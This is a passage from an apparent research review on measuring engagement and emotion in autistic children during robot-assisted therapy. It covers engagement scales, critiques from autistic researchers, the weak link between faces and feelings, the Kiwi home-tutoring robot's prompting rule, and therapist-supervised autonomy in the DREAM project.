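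The top level therefore requires more than obedience, but the levels below it mainly measure how much an adult had to prompt the child. A girl who is fascinated by NAO's fingers and ignores its request to dance would score low. A boy who needs ten seconds to take in a question might also score low if the therapist repeats it every three seconds. The same boy could score higher with a more patient therapist.

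The scale also does not measure whether a child is enjoying the session. A frightened child who refuses to take part and a bored one who ignores the robot can both receive a 1. Earlier versions of the scale had two grades of strong disengagement, which the team merged. A robot that adjusted its behaviour to raise this score would count quicker compliance as success, however the child felt.

#### The objection from autistic researchers

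Rizvi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?*, object to the goals behind much of this work. They reviewed 142 papers published between 2016 and 2022 about robots for autistic people. UC San Diego, where they did the work, reports in its summary, *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong*, that 93.5% of the research followed the medical model, which treats autism as a disorder to be cured. About 6% treated it as a difference that other people should accommodate. Rizvi, who is autistic, says that nearly 90% of researchers building such robots did not ask autistic people whether they needed the robots.

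Rizvi (2025) sets out the argument at more length in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*. The double empathy problem is the idea that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand. Yet in about 86% of the papers, only the autistic person had to adapt, for example by learning to make eye contact. Rizvi also objects to casting the robot as a mentor, because this implies that a machine is more socially competent than an autistic child. She cites research linking the view of autism as a deficit to social isolation and suicidal thoughts.

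The review classified any robot meant for therapy, diagnosis or skills training under the medical model, so the 93.5% figure measures how common those aims are, not how the children in those studies fared. The review does not examine engagement scales, and its coverage ends before QAMQOR, but the objection applies readily to the QAMQOR labels. One of the review's questions for researchers is whether non-autistic third parties have more say in the design than autistic users. In QAMQOR, adults chose the activities, defined engagement and scored it, and no level on the scale records whether the child wanted to continue.

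#### The case for measuring participation

People who develop robot therapy argue that children cannot learn from an activity they take no part in. In *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Therapy for Autistic Children*, Al-Nafjan, Alhakbani and Alabdulkareem (2023), who are not answering Rizvi, call participation in social, educational and therapeutic activities essential for acquiring the knowledge that development depends on. They think robots should follow the methods therapists already use, such as applied behaviour analysis, which teaches skills through principles of learning and motivation. They cite research in which long, intensive programmes of this kind improved language and daily living skills for most autistic children.

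From this point of view, counting prompts is reasonable. A therapist needs to know whether a child is following an exercise, and a child who needs fewer reminders than last month may be becoming more independent. Rizvi notes that autistic adults have expressed interest in developing social skills, and asks for technology that supports this while encouraging people to accept other ways of communicating. The disagreement is largely about who chooses the goal and whether a child's refusal counts as a failure or a legitimate response.

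The argument about learning justifies recording whether a child follows instructions, but not calling the result engagement and letting a robot treat it as a sign that the child is fine. Al-Nafjan and colleagues, who tested their system on five children, instead based their definition of engagement on the idea that an engaged child shows pleasant, excited emotion. That definition rightly excludes a child who obeys miserably, but it also excludes one who is quietly absorbed.

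### Assisting the therapist, and adjusting to each child

Rakhymbayeva and colleagues conclude that landmark-based software is not yet reliable enough for a robot to adapt to a new child on its own. They recommend calibrating the software with recordings of the child, then using it to support a therapist's judgement. Without calibration, its output would be little better than guesswork, and checking it might distract the therapist from the child.

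The gap between the random and child-independent scores probably overstates how much calibration could help, although the team uses it as a measure of that gain. On the random split, the models had trained on data from the same child in the same session, often from one second earlier. On the session-independent split, they could have trained on the child's other sessions, which is closer to what a clinic could arrange. The average five-level score there was only 0.20, against 0.18 for new children. Most of the advantage on the random split therefore seems to come from training on the same session.

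This does not show that calibration would fail. The team does not report how many of the test children also appeared in training under the session-independent split. It also trained the models on data from all the children together, whereas calibration would adjust a model to one child. To find out whether that helps, researchers would have to calibrate a model on a child's early sessions and test it on later ones.

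The computing would be quick. LightGBM, another of the tree-based models, took a median of 26 seconds to train on an ordinary processor. Labelling takes much longer, because someone has to score about 900 seconds for an average 15-minute session in the dataset.

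## Whether children's faces and gaze show what they feel

Software can be calibrated to a child only if the child's outward behaviour varies regularly with the child's feelings. Much commercial software also assumes that certain facial expressions signal the same feeling in everyone, so that a smile means happiness and a scowl means anger. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this the common view and quote a Microsoft website that described emotions as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". The toy robot Moxie also relies on faces, mainly tracking a child's facial expressions and choice of words, according to a researcher interviewed in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*

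### How often an angry child scowls

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how faces express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, which they call reliability, and how rarely they make it otherwise, which they call specificity.

Adults do not reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion. The review draws on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, who made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The reviewers treat 20% to 40% as weak evidence and 70% or more as strong. Few studies count how often a face appears without the emotion, so its specificity is mostly unknown.

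Children's faces are no easier to read than adults'. In one study, camera operators filmed families at home for four days. During squabbles with siblings, refusals from parents and other situations that the researchers classed as angry, children scowled only 16.2% of the time. They raised their voices 42% of the time and whined about 21% of the time, so a camera without a microphone would have missed most of the anger. The researchers argued that children raise their voices and whine to get something, and that a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

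Babies are even less consistent. Researchers held the arms of about 150 one-year-olds to make them angry. Only 24% of the babies made the face associated with anger, while 54% made the one associated with surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the expected fearful face and 37% made a joyful one. Some of these faces have a purely muscular cause. When a baby's mouth opens wide, the eyebrows also rise, which looks like surprise.

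Babies can't say what they feel, so the researchers had to assume that holding a baby's arm causes anger. Some babies may have been surprised instead, or found the mask funny. The low figures are therefore evidence against the common view only if the researchers guessed the babies' feelings correctly.

A rough calculation shows why specificity matters so much to anyone using the software. Suppose a child is angry for 10% of a session and scowls for 16.2% of that time. Suppose the child also scowls for 5% of the remaining time, perhaps from concentration or puzzlement. The chance that a scowl means anger is then

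(0.10 × 0.162) / (0.10 × 0.162 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.26

About three in four of the system's anger alarms would be false, and it would miss 84% of the anger. The 5% is hypothetical. Studies rarely report the true figure, so a developer would also have to assume one.

Barrett and colleagues think that faces carry some meaning. A baby's face, combined with voice and movement, signals distress, interest and arousal, and adults respond to it. This somewhat favours software that estimates valence and arousal, like the network trained on the Japanese and Serbian children, over software that names emotions.

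### The dispute over a weak link

Psychologists disagree about why people feeling the same emotion can show different expressions. In the basic-emotion approach, each emotion has a core expression, and people depart from it because they are hiding their feelings or following their culture's rules. Other theorists think the variation is part of the emotion itself. An angry person might scowl, smile or go blank, depending on what would help at that moment. Babies cannot yet mask their feelings deliberately, so if masking were the main reason for the variation, their faces should be more consistent than adults', and they don't seem to be. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) observe in *The emotion–facial expression link* that several recognition tools nevertheless take this link for granted.

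Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of six emotions. The average effect was 0.13 in studies that measured the complete predicted expression, and 0.23 when partial expressions counted as well. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with that of the predicted expression at 0.30 on average. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions, though researchers disagree about how to interpret the figures.

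Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They also object that the main analyses left out studies comparing the same person in different states and some studies of amusement, which they think would have strengthened the association.

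Both sides have a point. A correlation of 0.30 is decent evidence that emotions affect faces, but it means that the intensity of the expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in reported intensity (0.30 squared is 0.09), so a therapist would learn little about an individual child from it. The objection about same-person comparisons matters more for therapy. If people differ in how expressive they are but each is fairly consistent, studies that compare different people will understate how much a system could learn about one child over many sessions.

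A much larger study shows the same gap between groups and individuals. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of adults reacting to 2,185 short videos. The average facial reaction to each video predicted the average feelings reported well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from a single person's reaction were only modestly accurate, and a robot in a therapy session usually has only one child's reactions to interpret. Participants were told to use their faces expressively, which may have strengthened the link between expression and feeling. The researchers' affiliations include Hume AI, which develops emotion-recognition software.

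Cameras can also pick up changes that people can't see. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, filmed 110 students with an ordinary camera, a near-infrared camera and a thermal camera. The students watched videos chosen to evoke one of five states, including fear, disgust and amusement. Using signs such as blood flow and skin temperature, software identified the kind of video 43.65% of the time for students it had not been trained on, against 20% for guessing. Simhon and colleagues argue that the face therefore carries information beyond valence and arousal. The software was still wrong more than half the time, and it did worst on amusement (34%). The students also kept their heads on a chin rest, which few four-year-olds would tolerate.

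### Posed faces, adult faces

Many tests of emotion software use posed faces, which make the task easier. Someone asked to look angry will usually make the face that most people associate with anger, so using posed faces builds that association into the test. Barrett and colleagues found that posed expressions matched the expected faces much more closely than spontaneous ones did.

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (2020) tested the classifiers and human observers on 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions. The classifiers identified between 48% and 62% of the emotions correctly, and the human observers did better. The two best classifiers came close to the human observers on posed expressions, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous expressions, which are the kind a robot would encounter in a therapy session.

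Even posed expressions vary more when people act out a story. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers' judgements of a face also changed when they knew the scenario.

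In *Addressing Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), Howard, Zhang and Horvitz warned that many online emotion-recognition services had been trained mainly on adults and might be less accurate on younger or older faces. In a pilot study, they added a specialised classifier to an existing service. The recognition rate rose by 41.5% for the emotion that was hardest to detect in children, and by 17.3% overall. These gains suggest that much of the error came from the training data, though retraining cannot help a system detect a feeling that a face doesn't show.

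Two years later, Bryant and Howard, concerned about proposals to use emotion-detecting software for school security, tested eight commercial systems on several collections of children's expressions in *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems*. The systems did worse than earlier work had found for adults, and worse than human raters. Until then, roboticists had mostly evaluated emotion-reading robots by how engaged the children were, although a child can enjoy playing with a robot that misreads emotions.

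These commercial systems are now old, and some recent ones instead use multimodal language models, which take in images and sound as well as text and so can take account of what is happening around the child. An entry built on such models won Funk and colleagues' engagement contest. Context should help, judging by the photographs of actors. For example, a model that recognises that a child is threading beads might interpret a scowl as concentration.

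However, the contest tested only how well language models matched human coders' labels for engagement, so it does not show that they can read children's feelings. Language models have also learned from a great deal of text in which a scowl means anger, and they may have picked up this common view.

### Biased faces and biased labels

Software tends to do worse on groups that are rare in its training data. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Middle East Technical University found a demographic skew in two public image collections, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers find evidence of bias in facial expression data sets*. An obvious remedy is to add more faces from the underrepresented groups.

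Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023), in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, tested this remedy by varying the racial mix of the training images. With smaller collections of posed faces, F1 rose by 27.2 percentage points as the mix approached racial balance, and the results also became fairer. With larger and more varied collections, measures of fairness stayed roughly constant, so racial balance alone was not enough to make the results fairer.

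One possible reason is that the people who label the images are biased. Halberstadt, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Racialized Emotion Recognition Accuracy and Anger Bias of Children's Faces*, showed 178 prospective teachers short clips of Black and white child actors expressing six emotions. The teachers mistakenly saw anger more often in Black children than in white children, among both girls and boys.

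Because the children were acting, the researchers knew which emotion each clip was meant to show. With recordings of ordinary behaviour, coders have to judge the emotion without a known answer to check against. If a coder mistakes a Black boy's worried face for an angry one, the software is trained and tested as if "angry" were correct. Adding more pictures of Black boys with labels like this would reinforce the error.

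Classroom software has similar problems. *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis* examined bias from student selection, labels and data in two settings, one with 41 students and the other with 12. These groups are too small to establish how well the software works for a subgroup such as Black girls. The standard image collections concentrate on emotions such as fear and disgust and largely neglect confusion, frustration and boredom, which would be more useful to a teacher.

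Children could do the labelling instead of adults. Parsonage and colleagues had pupils judge one another's engagement as it happened, so the labellers knew the context. The researchers had not finished checking the pupils' judgements when they published the method. Children may know better than adults what a classmate's expression means, but they can be prejudiced too.

### Reading autistic expressions

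Observers may also misread a child whose expressions are unfamiliar to them. In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (Brewer, Biotti and colleagues, 2016), autistic and non-autistic people posed emotions, and observers recognised the autistic people's expressions less well.

Such misreading is one half of the double empathy problem, which the sociologist Damian Milton described in 2012. Treatment plans often address the other half by teaching autistic people to recognise the standard expressions, but Barrett and colleagues note that these skills do not carry over well to everyday life. This would be expected if the people they meet seldom make those expressions.

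In the experiment by Brewer and colleagues, autistic observers had no advantage in reading autistic faces. This suggests that the unusual expressions were particular to each person, not a shared style that outsiders misread. Software trained on many autistic children might therefore still misread the next one, as the QAMQOR models did with engagement. Posed expressions are an imperfect test, though, because someone who is bad at acting sad on request may look clearly sad when they actually are.

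People's answers about themselves could make up for some of what their faces don't show. Konishi, Kuwata and colleagues (2024), in *Self-administered questionnaires enhance emotion estimation of individuals with autism spectrum disorders*, recorded 25 autistic people (average age 22.8) in mock job interviews with a humanlike robot. Their software estimated arousal, valence and engagement better when it also had the participants' answers to questionnaires about autistic traits, social anxiety and sensory sensitivity. A non-verbal five-year-old can't complete such a questionnaire, so a parent would have to answer, and the parent may also misread the child.

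### Looking away to think

People often look away from someone's face while they work out an answer, because a face is distracting. Phelps, Doherty-Sneddon and Warnock (2006), in *Helping Children Think*, trained ten five-year-olds to do this. The children then did better on difficult questions than ten untrained children. A robot that treated every glance away as lost attention would discourage a habit that helps children think.

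*Gaze Aversion as a Cognitive Load Management Strategy in Autism Spectrum Disorder and Williams Syndrome* (Doherty-Sneddon, Riby and Whittle, 2012) reports that autistic children also look away to think. They may have another reason too, since Konishi and colleagues cite evidence that the constant movement of a human face can cause sensory and emotional overload. Looking at the wall may allow a child close to overload to keep listening.

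Eye trackers are a problem for some adults as well as children. In the experiment by Konishi and colleagues, seven of the 35 people who began could not complete the calibration.

### Calling a child's name

In *Human vs. NAO*, Srinet, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much children's looking depends on who is trying to get their attention. They recruited 45 non-autistic and 30 autistic children, aged 6 to 10, in Kanpur, India. While each child played with toys, an unfamiliar man, an unfamiliar woman and the robot NAO called the child's name. NAO used a male, a female and a robotic voice, and each of the five voices called three times.

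An observer scored eye contact as a full response and a head or body movement without eye contact as a partial one. The table gives the results for the 39 non-autistic and 24 autistic children with usable scores.

| Caller | Non-autistic: eye contact | Non-autistic: no response | Autistic: eye contact | Autistic: no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar man | 68% | 9% | 29% | 51% |
| Unfamiliar woman | 71% | 21% | 33% | 38% |
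| NAO, male voice | 58% | 17% | 65% | 10% |
| NAO, female voice | 44% | 20% | 69% | 14% |
| NAO, robotic voice | 51% | 23% | 79% | 6% |

The autistic children ignored the man about half the time when he called their names, but they rarely ignored the robotic voice. Their failure to look at him was evidently not due to a general inability to notice their names. A robot that measured attention by eye contact could therefore lead a therapist to greatly overestimate how well a child responds to people.

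All the children heard the callers in the same order, so novelty or tiredness may have influenced the differences between callers. Order alone seems less likely to explain why the two groups differed in opposite directions. A single observer scored every response, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

The researchers also used software to estimate engagement from how wide the children's eyes were open. It divides the height of the eye opening by its width and converts this ratio to a percentage:

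eye openness = (ratio − 0.18) / 0.12 × 100

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 100 count as 100. A ratio of 0.24 gives 50%, and 0.30 gives 100%. The formula doesn't take into account where the eyes are pointing. It also uses the same limits for every child, so a child with naturally narrow eyes will seem less engaged than a wide-eyed child looking at the same thing.

Among the non-autistic children, eye openness averaged 68% for the unfamiliar man and 45% for NAO's robotic voice, but looking time was 5.2 seconds for the man and 6.8 seconds for the robotic voice. The two measures ranked all five callers in opposite orders. A developer could therefore conclude that either the man or the robotic voice was the most engaging caller, depending on which measure they used.

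When the robot NAO called, the autistic children's eyes appeared to be open wider than the other children's. But the researchers had filmed the autistic children with one camera instead of three, to avoid distracting them, and had used different face-tracking software with stricter settings, so the difference may come partly from the equipment. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly the children looked or for how long.

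### Movements without an agreed meaning

In therapy, an adult usually tells the child what to do, which gives an observer some idea of what a movement is for. In *How Neurotypical and Autistic Children Interact Nonverbally with Anthropomorphic Agents*, Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues (2026) gave children far less direction. Fourteen children aged 7 to 12, ten of them autistic, met six animated characters on a television screen, including a penguin, a banana and a toilet. A hidden operator controlled the characters, and the researchers asked the children to interact without speaking.

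The researchers sorted the children's actions into physical, emotional and social behaviour. They classified pouting as a plain mouth movement 12 times, as anger three times and as sadness three times. They classified sticking out the tongue as a plain movement 18 times and as a taunt seven times. They could use the rest of the scene to tell these apart, which software that receives only the position of the mouth cannot do.

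Even with the whole scene on video, the researchers could not tell why four children, three of them autistic, kept repeating certain movements. One autistic child flapped a hand rapidly throughout the sessions. A researcher with expertise in autism thought the child might be testing whether the character would respond. A camp organiser had noticed the child sometimes holding both hands together, perhaps to suppress the flapping. The character should respond if the child was testing it, but if the child was trying to stop flapping, a response would draw attention to it.

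Another autistic child blinked often and forcefully, which might have been an involuntary habit or a message to the character. The formula for eye openness would have counted each blink as a drop in engagement.

One child mostly ignored the suggestion to use gestures and drew pictures instead. The child drew an igloo and a small penguin to ask the penguin character about its family, and put a pile of ice cubes beside the igloo. When the banana character showed little reaction to a drawing, the child held up a real banana from a lunchbox. The researchers had to leave this child out of the gesture analysis. A system that measured attention by gaze would have recorded that the child kept looking down at a piece of paper.

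## A home tutoring robot that detects when a child has stopped paying attention

If a robot stays in a child's home for a month, researchers can train software on the early sessions and test it on the later ones. In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children*, Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) did roughly this with recordings of seven autistic children. They also tested models on children whose recordings they had not used for training, and worked out when a robot should try to win back a child's attention.

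### A month with Kiwi

The children, three girls and four boys aged 3 to 7, played maths games on a tablet with Kiwi, a tabletop robot with an animated face. Kiwi acted as a space explorer who needed the child's help to get home. It gave a hint after each mistake and moved on to another game after more than five mistakes.

Kiwi worked without a human operator. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* describes the whole trial of 17 children, in which the robot's software learned by trial and error how hard to make the games and how much help to give. The software based these choices on the child's mistakes and requests for help, not on whether the child was paying attention. It needed more than 100 games to begin settling on a suitable level. Children who needed easier games were less engaged, perhaps because they had first played many that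 were too hard.

The 16 children who completed the trial gained an average of about seven points on each of two standard maths scales, where the national average is about 100. The trial had no control group, and all the children were also in full-time education and therapy, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to Kiwi.

Jain and colleagues analysed recordings of seven children, who were engaged 65% of the time on average, with individual children ranging from 48% to 84%. Every child's engagement fell over the month. One child's fell from 82% in the first tenth of the recordings to 19% in the last tenth.

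The earlier paper also analysed seven children and found an average of 65%, but it reported no trend across sessions (p = 0.99). It compared whole sessions, while Jain and colleagues divided each child's recordings into tenths. The two groups of children may also differ, since the earlier paper reports only two girls in the whole trial. The decline is therefore less certain than the 2020 paper suggests.

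### Two models and the lapses they missed

Jain and colleagues trained a generalised model on other children and tested it on a new child. They trained an individualised model on the first part of a child's own recordings and tested it on the rest. Both models combine 100 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For each second of video, each model estimates the probability that the child is engaged.

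For comparison, the team also trained models on a random sample of everyone's recordings.

| Training data | AUROC | Accuracy | Recall for disengagement | Precision for disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six other children | 0.88 | 81% | 57% | 72% |
| First half of the child's own recordings | 0.87 | 78% | 49% | 80% |
| Random half of all recordings | 0.91 | 92% | 86% | 92% |

Averaged over all the amounts of training data the team tried, recall for disengagement was 61% for the generalised models and 45% for the individualised ones. The team rounded the AUROC of both to about 90% and called this "accuracy" in the abstract. USC Viterbi's *Socially Assistive Robot Helps Children with Autism Learn* (2020), a news item from the researchers' university, reported that the robot could have detected engagement with 90% accuracy. The actual accuracy was about 80%, and always answering "engaged"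 would have been right about 65% of the time.

A model can have a high AUROC and still miss half the disengagement, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the seconds. Suppose it scores five engaged seconds at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and five disengaged seconds at 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. Every engaged second ranks above every disengaged one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But if the model labels a second disengaged only when the score is below 0.5, it detects two of the five disengaged seconds, a recall of 40%. A threshold of 0.72 would catch all five. In real recordings the two sets of scores overlap, so a higher threshold also flags more engaged seconds as disengaged.

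Individualised models are especially prone to this problem if a child's attention fades over the month. A model trained on the early weeks, when the child was mostly engaged, may score all the later seconds too high. It can still rank them well, but the threshold will be in the wrong place. Disengagement is also harder to learn because children can ignore a tablet in many more ways than they can use it. The recordings varied more when the children were disengaged.

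The random split has the same leakage as the one in QAMQOR. It is worse here because the team cut the video into one-second windows that overlapped by half a second, so a test window could share footage with a training window. Leakage raised recall from 57% to 86% but AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.91, so it would be hard to notice from the AUROC alone.

Even the test of the individualised models was somewhat generous. *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions*, by several of the same researchers, points out that cutting a child's recordings at a fixed percentage can split a session in two. The model then trains on the first half of a session and is tested on the second. For their new study, the researchers trained models on whole sessions and tested them on the next one. They estimated arousal and valence for four children from the same trial,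 and trained a personalised model to minimise

total error = α × error on the child's own recordings + (1 − α) × error on other children's recordings

where the software chose the weight α, between 0 and 1, to suit the child. For arousal, the AUROC was 0.87 with only the child's own recordings, 0.90 with only other children's, and 0.92 with the weighted mixture. For valence, the figures were 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86.

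This is better evidence for per-child calibration than the single-session study in Japan and Serbia could provide, because the benefit lasted until another visit. But the benefit was small, and a child's own recordings alone were less useful than those of three other children.

### When Kiwi would have spoken up

A robot that prompted a child at every lapse in attention would interrupt too often. Half of the lapses lasted four seconds or less, and the children returned to the game on their own after short ones. The longest quarter, those over 9.5 seconds, made up 75% of the disengaged time. During these, the children played with toys, turned to their siblings or walked off, and a caregiver usually had to bring them back.

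Jain and colleagues therefore proposed a rule aimed at long lapses. The robot averages the estimated probability of engagement over three seconds and prompts the child if the average is below 0.35. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.33, so the robot speaks.

Applied to the recordings with the generalised models, the rule would have prompted the child in 73% of long lapses, typically 2.5 seconds after the lapse began, and in only 5% of the shortest quarter of lapses. But it would have interrupted 15% of engaged stretches, or 17.7% according to the paper's supplementary results.

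Engaged stretches alternate with lapses, so 100 engaged stretches come with about 100 lapses, of which 25 are long by definition. The rule would produce

useful prompts: 0.73 × 25 ≈ 18

needless prompts: 0.15 × 100 = 15

With the supplementary figure, there would be 18 of each. Close to half of these prompts would therefore go to a child who was already engaged. The calculation leaves out about 50 lapses of medium length, for which the paper gives no separate figures.

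Changing the threshold or the averaging period alters the balance between missed lapses and false alarms. The table shows results for the same 100 engaged stretches and 25 long lapses, calculated from the supplementary figures.

| Threshold | Seconds averaged | Long lapses prompted | Engaged stretches interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 22 | 43 |
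| 0.35 | 1 | 21 | 25 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

The individualised models did worse. With a threshold of 0.35 and a three-second average, they would have caught 15 of the 25 long lapses and interrupted 18 engaged stretches.

If the robot misses a long lapse, the child practises less maths, or a parent steps in as they would have anyway. A needless prompt may make a child lose count halfway through a sum. If nearly half the prompts are needless, the child may also learn to ignore the rest. For a child who needs time to answer or finds sudden speech unpleasant, a threshold of 0.20 seems the better choice, even though it misses more than half of the long lapses.

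The robot would sometimes respond wrongly even when the model labelled the child's engagement correctly. The coders labelled a child who left the tablet as disengaged, whether the child was bored or overwhelmed, so under the rule the robot would call the child back in either case. They labelled a child who was arguing about the games as engaged, so the robot would give no help even if the child was furious with the games.

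*Calling for Backup* (2026) found that when a robot failed repeatedly, children drifted away from it and came back. The researchers interpret the drifting as problem-solving, because the children often went to find a person who could help. They advise designers to let the robot watch passively and give the child time to return, whereas Kiwi's rule usually triggers within three seconds. The Kiwi labels counted asking for help as engagement, but a model that relies heavily on gaze may not distinguish a child who turns to ask his mother a question from one who turns to watch television.

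### Why these models coped better with new children

With new children, the QAMQOR models did little better than guessing. AUROC can't be compared directly with the measures used in QAMQOR, but the recall figures allow a rough comparison. The generalised models trained on six children detected 91% of engaged seconds and 57% of disengaged ones, a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 52% for XGBoost on new children in QAMQOR. If children are engaged 65% of the time, the same recall figures imply a kappa of about 0.5, compared with 0.04 in QAMQOR. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain the gap.

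The features probably explain much of it. The QAMQOR models had only the positions of landmarks on the face, body and hands. Jain and colleagues came within 5% of their full results with just seven features:

- time elapsed in the session
- time since Kiwi last spoke
- the number of wrong answers
- the number of people in view
- the direction of the child's gaze
- the child's distance from the camera
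- the software's confidence that it had found the child's face

The first four don't describe the child's face or body, and none of the seven is a facial expression. This may be why a model trained on just one other child reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on six. A model that depended on how each child shows interest would presumably need many more examples.

Such features can also mislead. If long sessions and wrong answers usually went with disengagement, as seems likely, the model will be biased towards classing a child as disengaged when they keep getting sums wrong but are determined to finish.

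The home setting also made the task easier. The camera sat on top of the tablet, so a child who was playing usually faced it. In Kazakhstan, a wide-angle camera filmed children who were often moving about, and the labels depended largely on the therapist's spoken prompts, which the models did not receive as input. The children in the Kiwi trial had mild to moderate autism and intelligence scores above 70, while two thirds of those in QAMQOR were non-verbal.

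Some of the disengagement in the home recordings was also very easy to detect. A child who had left the camera's view counted as disengaged, whereas Rakhymbayeva and colleagues removed every frame without a child. Caregivers sometimes pointed the camera at the floor when a child took a break, so some of the models' score may have come from detecting that no one was in view.

Empty frames are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The later study of arousal and valence excluded moments when the child had left the view. When its models were tested on a child whose data they had not been trained on, they still reached an AUROC of 0.90 for arousal, defined as how actively the child was interacting with the robot. The study included only four children, who were close in age and used the same robot and games. A new child in a different home, with a different robot, would be a harder test.

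### The caregiver's voice

Caregivers were present at every session, and some prompted the children a great deal. In November 2026, Hong and colleagues compared the children's and caregivers' voices when the child was engaged with their voices when the child was disengaged. Of 22 voice features, ten differed between the two states for the children and five for the caregivers. The caregivers' voices changed in the same direction as the children's, but by about half as much or less.

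The caregivers also spoke more quietly and slowly when the child was engaged. A plausible explanation is that they raised their voices and talked faster to bring a distracted child back. If so, software that analyses all the sound in the room may partly be detecting the caregiver's reaction to the child's distraction.

This would also explain why the caregiver's voice was informative in some homes and useless in others. In *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a model that used only the caregiver's voice had an AUROC of 0.49 for one child, no better than guessing, and its best result for any child was 0.62. The researchers suggest that the difference depends on how actively the caregiver prompted the child. A robot that relied on this signal would work best in homes where a parent already prompts the child.

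The child's voice is often missing. After discarding overlapping speech, the researchers had about 12,800 clips of the children, each no longer than a second, from about 75,000 seconds of recording. A robot that relied only on the child's voice would have no usable sound at least 83% of the time.

### Trying it with a child in the room

Jain and colleagues applied the prompting rule to the recordings after the trial. Kiwi never used the rule, so they could count the prompts it would have produced but not see how a child would respond to one.

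The researchers found that children were engaged about 70% of the time when Kiwi had spoken in the previous minute, and less than 50% of the time when it had been silent for longer. They take this as support for using well-timed speech to hold a child's attention. But Kiwi gave hints after mistakes and instructions for new games. A child who has wandered off doesn't make mistakes or start new games, so the child's inattention may have caused the robot's silence.

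A trial could settle this by having the robot prompt the child in a random half of the lapses it detects and stay quiet in the rest, then comparing how soon the child starts paying attention again. It should also measure how much the child learns.

A live system would also have to cope with other people. Siblings, friends and neighbours regularly interrupted the Kiwi sessions, but the system was designed for one child at a time. *Autonomous disengagement classification and repair in multiparty child-robot interaction* (McElvaine, Salomons and colleagues, 2016) covers the harder case of several children, where a robot must also decide whom to address.

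*Personalized robot interventions for autistic children* (2021) reports that robot sessions customised to each autistic child increased the children's engagement and attention. The researchers ran a pilot with six children and then a longer study, in which their automatic attention score was 82.4% accurate. Because they used that score to show the improvement, any behaviour a child learned that the software mistook for attention would also have counted as progress.

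## Robots supervised by a therapist: the DREAM project

Kiwi worked without an operator, so nobody could have overruled it if it had misread a child. The DREAM project, which the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2019, tried giving a robot less independence than Kiwi had but more than Wizard of Oz control allows. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) calls this supervised autonomy. A therapist gives the robot goals, the robot works towards them by itself, and the therapist can override any action before the robot carries it out. The team ruled out full autonomy because the software would sometimes choose badly, and in therapy every action should suit the child's state.

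### One exercise from start to finish

The child sat at a small table opposite the robot NAO, often with a touchscreen between them. Three ordinary cameras and two depth cameras recorded the child. One therapist sat at the side of the table. A second therapist, the supervisor, sat behind the child and monitored the software (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020, *The DREAM Dataset*).

One exercise trained joint attention, which means following another person's cues to look at the same thing. At the hardest level, NAO turns its head towards a picture on the touchscreen without pointing or speaking. A full cycle goes like this:

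1. The therapy script specifies the response the child should make, here a look at that picture, and how long the child has to make it.
2. The software finds landmarks on the child's face, works out which way the head is turned and where the irises are, and combines these into a line of gaze.
3. Classifiers trained on sessions that therapists had annotated estimate the probability of each behaviour they cover. A second stage combines these probabilities with the history of the session to judge the child's performance and engagement.
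4. The system proposes NAO's next action, which is praise if the child looked at the right picture and an invitation to try again if not.
5. The supervisor lets the proposal stand, or denies it on a screen and selects another action.

Suppose a girl follows NAO's gaze to a picture below her, moving her eyes but barely her head. Her eyelids cover part of her irises, so the software misjudges where she is looking. Cao, Esteban and colleagues (2019), in *Robot-Enhanced Therapy*, list eyelids, large head movements and changes in lighting among the difficulties of estimating gaze. The robot proposes telling her to try again, but the supervisor, who saw her look, rejects the proposal and selects praise.

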